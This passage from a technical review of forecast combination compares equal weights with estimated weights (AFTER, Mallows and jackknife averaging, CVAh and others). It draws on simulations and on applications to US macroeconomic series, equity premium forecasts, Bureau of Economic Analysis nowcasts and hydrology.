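To remedy this, Qian and colleagues treat the simple average, AFTER and regression weights as three new forecasts and apply AFTER to them. They prove that the resulting forecast's average risk exceeds that of the simple average by at most a constant divided by $T$. On survey forecasts of US inflation, growth and unemployment from 1968 to 1990, its MSFE ranged from 10 per cent below to 3 per cent above the simple average's. The MSFE of regression weights was 64 to 117 per cent above the simple average's. The formula for estimation error would suggest roughly this, because the regressions combined 13 or 14 forecasters and began with only about 22 quarters of data. With that little data, thirteen free weights add at least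 59 per cent to the MSFE. Qian and colleagues conclude that the puzzle largely disappears once the simple average is a candidate, although with three candidates the average can still be slightly better.

### Why tests rarely find a difference

Even a real gain over equal weights is hard to detect. In the two-forecast example, a forecaster who knew the best weight would need about 365 forecasts, or 91 years of quarterly data, before the gain of 0.039 reached two standard errors.

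Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) centre their explanation on this problem in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*. Forecasters usually estimate each model first and then the weights, and researchers then test whether the weighted combination is more accurate than the equal-weight average. Frazier and colleagues show that estimating the weights adds almost no sampling variation to the test statistic, because the expected loss is flat at the best weight and small errors in the weight hardly change it. Estimating the models' coefficients adds much more variation, enough to hide even large differences between the weights. The statistic also does not follow the normal distribution that researchers use for its critical values.

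They simulated the same kind of AR(2) design as Smith and Wallis, but with estimated coefficients, and used half of each sample for estimation and half for evaluation. When equal weights were best, a test with a nominal error rate of 5 per cent almost never rejected them. When the best weight was 0.25, the test rejected equal weights less than half the time at every sample size below 1,000 observations.

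Low power explains why studies find no significant gain from estimated weights, but not why the equal-weighted average often has the lower error, as it did in most of Elliott's survey groups. The lower error must come from estimation error in the weights or a relationship that changes over time.

Frazier and colleagues recommend estimating the models and the weights together, in one step, so that the coefficients minimise the error of the combination. In an application to daily returns on the S&P 500 index, the puzzle appeared with some volatility models and vanished with one-step estimation. For linear models and squared error, however, one-step estimation is the same as a single regression on all the regressors. This is the correct model in the AR(2) design, but in a short sample with many regressors it is the largest model and has the high variance that averaging was meant to avoid.

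*The Simulacrum* (2026) also avoids fitting the component models first. It trains a neural network to estimate the best weights directly from a series. The training series are simulated, and each mixes an exponential smoothing process and an autoregressive moving-average process in random proportions. The true weight is therefore known for every training series, but the estimates are useful for real data only to the extent that the simulated mixtures resemble it.

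### Forecasts from unknown models

Most of this evidence concerns weights estimated from past forecast errors. It applies only partly to Mallows and leave-out weights, which use the whole sample and allow for the number of coefficients in each model. If a forecaster has 120 quarters of data and needs the first 60 to estimate the models, she has 60 past forecast errors, while leave-one-out estimation gives her 120. Sampling error can still make Mallows and leave-out weights worse than equal weights, as in the earlier risk table for two nested models, and shifts in the relationship between the predictors and the outcome distort them too.

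Neither method works for survey forecasts, because economists who answer surveys do not report how they made their forecasts. Only their past errors are available, and there are often few of these because forecasters join, leave and skip quarters.

Equal weights may also waste information in this setting. *Combining forecasts – forty years later* (Wallis, 2011) revisits an argument by Granger. Suppose ten forecasters each average the same public signal with a private signal of their own, and all the signals have independent errors with variance 1. Each forecast then has an MSFE of 0.5, and the average of the ten forecasts has an MSFE of 0.275. Someone who saw all eleven signals could reach 0.091.

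No weights that sum to one can beat the average here, because the ten forecasters are interchangeable. But every forecaster includes the public signal, so the average gives it a weight of one half when the best weight is one eleventh. As a result, the average has three times the mean squared error of the best forecast from the same information. Anyone who also has the public signal can correct this by multiplying the average by 1.82 and subtracting 0.82 times the signal.

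*Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) proposes a correction that needs only past errors. If the errors of the combined forecast are correlated over time, the forecaster can use the latest error to adjust the next forecast. Correcting the simple average requires far fewer estimates than correcting every forecast in the pool.

### Who chose the forecasts

Wang and colleagues stress that simple averages need accurate forecasts that differ from one another. In the case of two independent regressors, the average of two forecasts has an MSFE of 1.5. Adding a third forecast based on an irrelevant regressor raises the MSFE to 1.89 in large samples. Adding an exact copy of one of the two forecasts instead raises it to 1.56, because the copied forecast counts twice. Qian and colleagues found in simulations that such additions made the simple average less accurate but left AFTER almost unchanged.

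In most published comparisons, someone has already removed the poor candidates. Qian and colleagues simulated this screening with 20 regressors, of which seven mattered. They found the best model of each size, ranked these 20 models with a selection criterion, and combined the top ones. With the best 16 models, AFTER's error was 5.5 per cent lower than the simple average's, while the error from regression weights was 15 per cent higher. With the best two, both methods' errors were within 2 per cent of the simple average's.

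Equal weights on a screened pool are therefore partly estimated, because the screening used data to set some weights to zero. Survey forecasters do something similar when they discard their own failed models before answering. A forecaster who starts from a raw list of regressions has to screen it herself, and the simple average of the whole list can be far worse than the averages reported in the literature.

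## Forecast accuracy in simulations and on real data

Much of the evidence for equal weights comes from comparisons that used already screened pools of forecasts and estimated the competing weights from past errors. A fair test of Mallows and leave-out weights instead requires every method to combine the same fitted models. Simulations allow this and also reveal the true risk, while real data show whether the gains persist when the researcher has not designed the data-generating process.

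### An unscreened list of nested models

When he proposed MMA for forecasting in 2008, Hansen simulated 20,000 samples of 200 observations for each setting, fitted 13 nested models to each sample, and compared eleven ways of turning their one-step forecasts into a single forecast.

In Hansen's regression design, the outcome depends on an intercept and 12 independent regressors, each an AR(1) with coefficient 0.5. The smallest candidate model has only the intercept, and each larger one adds the next regressor. Hansen used eight coefficient patterns. In six of them the coefficients shrink steadily along the list, as they would if the forecaster had ordered the regressors from most to least important. He scaled each pattern so that the regressors explained between 10 and 90 per cent of the outcome's variance. In his autoregressive design, the series is an infinite moving average of past shocks,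 with one of four coefficient patterns, and the candidates are the AR(0) to the AR(12). Two of the patterns are exactly an AR(1) and an AR(2), so the candidates include the true model only in those two cases.

The table gives each method's maximum regret, which is the largest gap in any setting between its estimation risk and that of the best of the eleven methods. Hansen multiplied the risks by $n/\sigma^2$ before comparing them.

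| Method | Regression design | Autoregressive design |
|---|---|---|
| MMA | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Smoothed AIC | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| Granger–Ramanathan, weights on the simplex | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| AIC selection | 6.8 | 2.7 |
| Selection by past forecast errors | 8.0 | 3.5 |
| Smoothed BIC | 14.8 | 2.7 |
| BIC selection | 20.1 | 4.1 |
| Granger–Ramanathan, unrestricted | 37.1 | 31.2 |
| Bates–Granger | 70.0 | 3.0 |
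| Median forecast | 145.0 | 3.3 |
| Equal weights | 146.0 | 100.0 |

Dividing these figures by 200 gives them as shares of the noise variance. MMA was never more than 1.3 per cent of the noise variance behind the best method, and smoothed AIC was never more than 2 per cent behind. Equal weights were behind by 73 per cent of the noise variance in their worst setting. MMA's lead over its closest rivals is therefore small, but its lead over equal weights is large in the worst case.

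Equal weights did so badly because of the small models in the pool. Regressor $k$ is missing from $k$ of the 13 models, so the simple average multiplies its coefficient by $(13-k)/13$. When the regressors explain 90 per cent of the variance, the signal has a variance of 9. If the third regressor carried all of it, equal weights would add a squared bias of $200\times9\times(3/13)^2=96$ to the summed risk. If the fourth carried all of it, they would add 170. Dropping the smallest models before averaging would avoid most of this bias.

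In the autoregressive design, the median forecast had a regret of 3.3, while the mean had a regret of 100. This suggests that a few very poor models, such as the AR(0) when the series is persistent, caused most of the mean's regret. Bates–Granger weights, which shrink as a model's past errors grow, also performed well in this design.

No method was best in every setting. Smoothed BIC and Bates–Granger weights did well in some settings and badly in others. In all or nearly all settings, smoothed AIC beat selection by AIC, smoothed BIC beat selection by BIC, and MMA beat smoothed AIC.

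The design suits MMA because the forecasts are one step ahead, the error variance is constant, the data are stationary and the regressors are mostly in the right order. Maximum regret also favors methods that are never far behind, even if they are rarely the best. A forecaster who knows her regressors explain little would care about different settings from the one that produced the 146. The results did not depend on having 13 models, though, since Hansen found the same pattern with only the seven smallest.

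Cheng and Hansen found a milder version of the same weakness in a simulation with 100 indicators and 100 periods. Four factors drive the indicators, and two of them, with their lags, drive the outcome. The forecaster estimates the factors and averages nested models that add regressors in a fixed order: an intercept, lags of the outcome, the current factors, then lags of the factors. Cheng and Hansen set the maximum number of lags to zero, two, four or nine. Equal weights had a low MSFE when the maximum was four and a high one otherwise, especially at zero. The ranking of the other methods changed little across the four settings.

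The order in which regressors enter probably explains this. With no lags there are only about six models, and most of them lack at least one current factor. With four lags, nearly two thirds of the models contain all the current factors. With nine, the largest models have about 50 coefficients for 100 observations, and the simple average gives them as much weight as any other. Four lags is a good compromise here, but a forecaster could not learn that from the equal-weights method itself.

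### Horizon, sample size and the number of factors

In the same simulations, the gain from leave-h-out weights depended on the forecast horizon. Cheng and Hansen compared CVAh with JMA, MMA, smoothed BIC, equal weights and model selection by AIC, BIC, Mallows' criterion and cross-validation, with 10,000 samples per setting. For one-step-ahead forecasts, CVAh is the same method as JMA. It was about as accurate as MMA, and both were more accurate than the remaining methods unless the factors explained very little of the outcome.

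For longer horizons, the simulations used forecast errors that followed a moving average whose coefficients were powers of a number between 0.1 and 0.9. CVAh had the lowest MSFE for nearly all values of this number, and its lead grew with both the horizon and the persistence of the error. Eight steps ahead, when this number was 0.8, the MSFE of CVAh was 80 per cent of that of the full regression. It was about 3 per cent lower than with MMA, 7 per cent lower than with smoothed BIC and 10 per cent lower than with selection by BIC or cross-validation. Even at this horizon, averaging instead of selecting mattered more than using the correct penalty for overlapping errors.

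The pool in that design contains a small model that comes close to the truth. Cheng and Hansen (2016) tested harder cases in *Comment*, a reply to an article by Carrasco and Rossi about data with many factors. With 20 factors and one-step forecasts, BIC selection and smoothed BIC did better than CVAh when the signal was weak and worse when it was strong. Four steps ahead, CVAh was best in nearly all settings. With 40 factors, the BIC methods improved relative to CVAh, and all three methods were nearly equal at four steps.

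They also reran two of Carrasco and Rossi's own designs with 100 indicators and one-step forecasts. With four factors, all the methods did equally well. With 50 relevant factors, the sample size made the difference:

- With 50 periods, CVAh had a clearly lower MSFE than smoothed BIC and BIC selection.
- With 100 periods, the gap was smaller.
- With 200 or 300 periods, there was no gap.

One of Carrasco and Rossi's own methods, which shrinks the coefficients instead of averaging models, appeared to do even better with 50 periods. Cheng and Hansen did not plot equal weights in these comparisons, so the results only compare averaging with selection.

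Liu and Kuo varied the sample size from 100 to 1,000 in a simulation with seven nested models, an outside regressor and error variances that depend on it. In most settings, MMA, JMA, smoothed AIC and Liu and Kuo's plug-in weights had similar risks. Smoothed BIC had a much lower risk in large samples when the errors were close to uncorrelated, because a small model then captured nearly everything. It did poorly in most other settings, as expected from its heavier penalty.

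In a simulation with all 32 subsets of five regressors, MMA, JMA and smoothed AIC performed almost identically when the error variances were equal. When they were unequal, smoothed AIC had a much higher risk than MMA, and JMA did better than MMA only if the regressors were weakly or moderately correlated. Simple averages of all models with the same number of regressors did well only if that number suited the strength of the signal, which the forecaster would not know.

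### Pools that lack the right terms

Weights can only reduce the error that comes from choosing among the candidates. Schomaker and Heumann (2018), in *When and when not to use optimal model averaging*, show how little this can be. They drew 500 observations of ten correlated regressors and compared MMA over nested models with the full regression, selection by AIC, and smoothed AIC and BIC weights. Over 5,000 samples, they computed the average squared error in estimating the predictable part of the outcome:

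| Method | Linear truth: error in the predictable part | Nonlinear truth: MSFE |
|---|---|---|
| Full regression | 1.214 | 22.38 |
| Selection by AIC | 1.261 | 22.34 |
| Smoothed AIC | 1.197 | 31.72 |
| Smoothed BIC | 1.526 | 22.36 |
| MMA | 1.213 | 22.39 |
| Super learning | not included | 21.47 |
| Super learning with averaging methods in the pool | not included | 21.12 |

When the true model is linear, seven of the ten regressors matter, and MMA improved on the full regression by only 0.1 per cent. The full regression is hard to improve on here because it has only 11 coefficients for 500 observations. The regressors are also in a bad order for nested models. The first two are irrelevant and the strongest are the fifth and sixth, so every model with a strong regressor also contains both irrelevant ones. The noise variance is about 55, so even the gap between the best and worst methods is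 less than 1 per cent of the MSFE.

In the nonlinear simulation, the outcome depends on the square of one regressor and the product of two others, but the first five methods in the table average or select among models that are linear in the original regressors. The noise has a variance of about 20.1, which leaves the full regression with an estimation risk of about 2.3. Only about $20.1\times11/500=0.44$ of that comes from estimating the coefficients. The remaining 1.85 is bias that all these linear models share, so no choice of weights can remove it. The 31.72 for smoothed AIC is hard to reconcile with the rest of the column, since selection by AIC scored 22.34.

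Super learning is a form of K-fold averaging over different kinds of methods, here including random forests, the lasso and flexible additive models. Adding MMA, JMA and an average of lasso fits to the pool lowered the MSFE from 21.47 to 21.12. In the larger pool, MMA and JMA with squared regressors each got a weight of 0.16, and lasso averaging with squared regressors got 0.34. MMA and JMA on the original regressors got 0.0002 each. Comparing the super learner with stand-alone MMA is not quite fair to MMA, because only the super learner could use squares and interactions. The useful test would be MMA alone on the pool with squares, but the table of results does not include it.

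Schomaker and Heumann mainly argue that these weights are designed for prediction and give little information about the uncertainty of individual coefficients. In the linear case, nominal 95 per cent intervals around the MMA estimate of the smallest true effect contained that effect in only 60 per cent of samples.

### 143 US quarterly series

The largest application with fitted nested models is Cheng and Hansen's forecast of 143 US macroeconomic series, using data that Stock and Watson compiled. The series run from the second quarter of 1960 to the end of 2008. The 51 nested models each contain four lags of the series and between 0 and 50 factors. For each forecast, Cheng and Hansen estimated the models and the weights on the latest 100 quarters.

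Their benchmark is a fixed model with five factors, which Stock and Watson found to beat an AR(4) for more than three quarters of the series. For each series they divided a method's root mean squared error (the square root of the MSFE) by the benchmark's. The table gives the median of these ratios over the 143 series, so a median below one means the method beat the five-factor model for more than half of them.

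| Method | 1 quarter ahead | 2 quarters ahead | 4 quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVAh | 1.003 | 0.992 | 0.985 |
| JMA | 1.003 | 0.996 | 0.994 |
| MMA | 1.009 | 1.004 | 1.007 |
| Equal weights | 1.030 | 1.011 | 0.999 |
| Bayesian model averaging | 1.014 | 1.009 | 1.014 |
| Dropping factors with low t-ratios | 1.048 | 1.030 | 1.048 |
| Regression on all 50 factors | 1.110 | 1.087 | 1.066 |

One quarter ahead, none of the methods beat the five-factor model for most series. But the choice of five factors came from earlier research on the same data, and a forecaster with a new data set would have no such guide. Without that knowledge, CVAh and JMA came within 0.3 per cent of the five-factor model, while the simple average of all 51 models was 3 per cent worse.

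At four quarters the order changes, with CVAh improving on the benchmark by 1.5 per cent and equal weights moving ahead of MMA. This is consistent with MMA's penalty being too light when forecast errors overlap. Squaring the ratios gives a median MSFE ratio of 0.970 for CVAh and 0.998 for equal weights, a gap of about 3 per cent. The gap comes mainly from series that are hard to forecast with many factors. In the best 25 per cent of cases the two methods do about equally well, with ratios of at most 0.964 for CVAh and 0.967 for equal weights. In the worst 25 per cent the ratios are at least 1.012 for CVAh and 1.030 for equal weights.

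Changing the estimation window to 75 or 125 quarters made little difference to the results. Four quarters ahead, the median for CVAh was 0.988 with the 75-quarter window and 0.983 with the 125-quarter window, while the median for equal weights was 1.002 with both. This consistency is reassuring, but the three windows are not independent tests because they produce forecasts of largely the same quarters.

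Cheng and Hansen also scored the methods by cross-validation over 1985 to 2008, with up to 100 factors. Four quarters ahead, CVAh was again best, with a median of 0.958 against 0.978 for equal weights. One quarter ahead, CVAh scored 0.992, slightly behind Bayesian averaging (0.991), dropping factors with low t-ratios (0.990) and a related shrinkage method (0.987). Cross-validation is a weaker test of real forecasting than the rolling windows, because it estimates the models partly on data from after the date being predicted.

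None of these differences was tested for significance. Each series has fewer than 100 forecasts, which makes a 3 per cent gap in MSFE hard to establish. Many of the 143 series move together, so they provide less evidence than 143 independent series would. The medians also don't show how often one method beat another on the same series.

As in the simulations, the pool of models puts equal weights at a disadvantage. Half of the 51 models have more than 25 factors, and few forecasters would include them in a simple average. A comparison with equal weights on only the models with up to, say, ten factors would be more interesting.

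### Stock returns

Liu and Kuo forecast the quarterly US equity premium, the return on the S&P 500 minus the Treasury bill rate, with ten predictors such as the dividend yield and inflation. They averaged the models built from all 1,024 subsets of the predictors, plus a model that always forecasts zero. The data start in 1947, and the first of the 188 forecasts is for the first quarter of 1965. They re-estimated the models and weights each quarter on all earlier data, so the sample grew from 72 to 259 observations.

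The benchmark is the historical average return, which individual predictors rarely beat. MMA, JMA and Liu and Kuo's plug-in weights had lower cumulative squared error than this benchmark throughout the evaluation period. Among these three, the plug-in weights did best, followed by JMA and then MMA. Smoothed AIC and smoothed BIC were ahead of the historical average until 1997 but behind it afterwards.

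Liu and Kuo ran one formal test, comparing the historical average with their preferred plug-in weights, the variant that leaves the noise in the estimated bias. Forecasts with these weights had an MSFE 2.23 per cent lower, with a p-value of 0.025. The Clark–West test they used adjusts for the noise that estimated coefficients add to a forecast. Rejecting its null hypothesis is evidence that the predictors contain some information, but not necessarily that the combination will have a lower MSFE. They did not test the plug-in weights against MMA, JMA or any simple average.

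Liu and Kuo included complete subset averages, which give equal weight to all models with a given number of predictors. These matched the plug-in weights when each model had four or five predictors, and did worse with any other number. The comparison favors the simple average, because the forecaster would have had to know in 1965 that four or five was the right number. But it also shows that choosing 1,025 weights freely gave no better forecasts than equal weights with a well-chosen number of predictors.

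Other studies of the equity premium are less favourable to estimated weights. Qu and colleagues found that equal weights beat MMA and JMA, and Sun and colleagues found that both methods did worse than the historical average for many starting dates. Liu and Kuo's cumulative measure begins in 1965, so an early lead still shows decades later even if the method gains nothing more. The candidate models also differ between the studies, and no one has rerun all the methods on the same pool of models and the same period.

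### Short samples in the national accounts

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes its first estimate of consumer spending on services about a month after the quarter ends, before most of the quarterly survey data arrive, and later revises it. Researchers at the Bureau tested whether nowcasts, which here are forecasts of a quarter that has just ended, could make the revisions smaller.

In a first round of tests, Hood (2019) and co-authors combined nowcasts from 12 regressions for each of 85 spending components. Half of the regressions used a monthly indicator for the component and half used two common factors, with varying numbers of lags. At least one method beat the Bureau's existing procedure for 69 components. The best method was the mean or median of the 12 nowcasts for 34 of these, a single regression chosen by the AIC (corrected for small samples) for 26, and weights based on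 the AIC, the BIC or past errors for the remaining 9. Hood and co-authors read this as another instance of the forecast combination puzzle. They did not include MMA or JMA.

Chen and Hood (2020), in *Nowcasting of Advance Estimates of Personal Consumption of Services*, added both, along with trimmed means and a scheme that weights each model by its log-likelihood. They had 88 components and at most 42 quarters of data, from 2009 to 2019. They estimated on the first 75 per cent of the quarters, then nowcast the remaining ten or so one at a time, adding each quarter to the estimation data before nowcasting the next.

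The log-likelihood weights were best for 40 components. A single selected regression was best for 17, and one of the four simple averages (the mean, the median and two trimmed means) was best for 13. The existing procedure was best for 8, and MMA and JMA were best for 2 each.

Counting winners is a crude way to compare methods. Four similar averages split their wins, and a method that always comes second gets none. The mean was best for only one component, which makes it look as poor as MMA and JMA. For the 20 health care components, Chen and Hood report every method's result, and averaging these gives a different impression:

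| Method | Average change in the size of revisions |
|---|---|
| Log-likelihood weights | −18.8 per cent |
| Equal weights | −15.3 per cent |
| Selected indicator regression | −12.3 per cent |
| JMA | −11.7 per cent |
| MMA | −11.1 per cent |
| Smoothed AIC | −7.0 per cent |

Equal weights had smaller revisions than JMA for 15 of the 20 components and than MMA for 14. The median and the two trimmed means did about as well as equal weights. Weights are hard to estimate from samples this short. The largest regression has 15 coefficients, and the estimation sample starts with about 31 quarters. If the regressors were normal and the model had no bias, its estimation risk would be about $0.48\sigma^2$ in the sample and $1.0\sigma^2$ at a new observation, so the Mallows penalty would be far too small. JMA corrects for this, but it still chooses 12 weights from 31 noisy prediction errors.

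The success of the log-likelihood weights is odd. In the paper's formula, each weight is a model's log-likelihood divided by the sum over all models. For growth rates with a typical error of 2 per cent and 31 observations, the log-likelihood is about 77. A model with a third less residual variance would have a log-likelihood of about 84, and so get only 8 per cent more weight. The weights should therefore be nearly equal and give results close to those of equal weights. But for the output of non-profit nursing homes, the log-likelihood weights cut revisions by 20.3 per cent, while equal weights cut them by 1.9 per cent. Until someone explains the difference, it would be unwise to adopt this scheme because of its 40 wins.

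Chen and Hood report that nowcasting reduced revisions for 91 per cent of the components, counting a component as improved if any of the 12 methods beat the Bureau's existing procedure in the test quarters. A forecaster would not have known in advance which method to use, and with about ten quarters per component, some of the wins must be luck. Chen and Hood did not test the differences statistically. The published version, *Nowcasting of advance estimates of personal consumption of Services* (Chen and Hood, 2025), reports smaller revisions for over 90 per cent of components, with the largest reductions above 60 per cent. Both versions compare nowcasting with the existing procedure, so the results support nowcasting in general but have little bearing on the choice between estimated and equal weights.

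### Forecasts from outside models

In all these comparisons the forecaster fitted the regressions herself. *Comparison of point forecast accuracy of model averaging methods in hydrologic applications* (Diks and Vrugt, 2010) tested averaging methods on two hydrological systems. Methods that required the weights to be nonnegative and sum to one gave less accurate forecasts than unrestricted Granger–Ramanathan regression weights.

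Hansen's result was the opposite, with a maximum regret of 37.1 for the unrestricted weights and 4.0 for the restricted ones. Two differences could explain this. Models of rivers or soils may share a systematic error, which weights on the simplex cannot correct. If every model's forecast is 10 per cent too low, so is every weighted average of them, but regression weights that sum to 1.11 remove the error. Hydrologists also often have long records, which reduce estimation error. With eight models and 1,000 past forecasts, estimating eight free weights adds about 0.8 per cent to the MSFE if the errors are independent, and more if they are not. Estimation error can be much larger with Hansen's 200 observations and 13 nearly identical forecasts.

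In simulations with 10,000 observations, Zou and colleagues also found that the combined forecast was more accurate when the weights did not have to sum to one. In both cases, the restriction reduces accuracy once the sample is long enough and the individual forecasts are biased or each captures only part of the signal.

For survey forecasts, whose records are short, the simple average tends to beat estimated weights, as Elliott and Qian and colleagues found.

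### Which method won, by setting

The table below includes the survey results from the previous section. A dash means that the setting has no single horizon or sample size.

| Setting | What the weights combine | Horizon | Observations | Most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen, simulation | 13 nested models | 1 period | 200 | MMA (lowest maximum regret) |
| Cheng and Hansen, simulation with 4 factors | nested models | 1 period | 100 | CVAh and MMA about equal |
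| Cheng and Hansen, simulation with 4 factors | nested models | 8 periods | 100 | CVAh |
| Cheng and Hansen, simulation with 50 factors | nested models | 1 period | 50 | CVAh, ahead of the BIC methods |
| Cheng and Hansen, simulation with 50 factors | nested models | 1 period | 200 to 300 | no clear winner |
| Schomaker and Heumann, simulation with nonlinear truth | nested linear models | no time order | 500 | super learning; MMA no better than the full regression |
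| Cheng and Hansen, 143 US series | 51 nested models | 1 quarter | 100 | fixed five-factor model, with CVAh and JMA close behind |
| Cheng and Hansen, 143 US series | 51 nested models | 4 quarters | 100 | CVAh |
| Liu and Kuo, US equity premium | 1,025 models, mostly not nested | 1 quarter | 72 to 259 | plug-in weights, level with the best subset averages |
| Chen and Hood, US health care spending | 12 regressions, partly nested | current quarter | about 31 to 41 | log-likelihood weights, then the four simple averages |
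| Elliott, US survey of forecasters | outside forecasts, in groups of three | – | from 15 | equal weights in 64 per cent of groups |
| Diks and Vrugt, two hydrological systems | outside forecasts | – | – | unrestricted regression weights |
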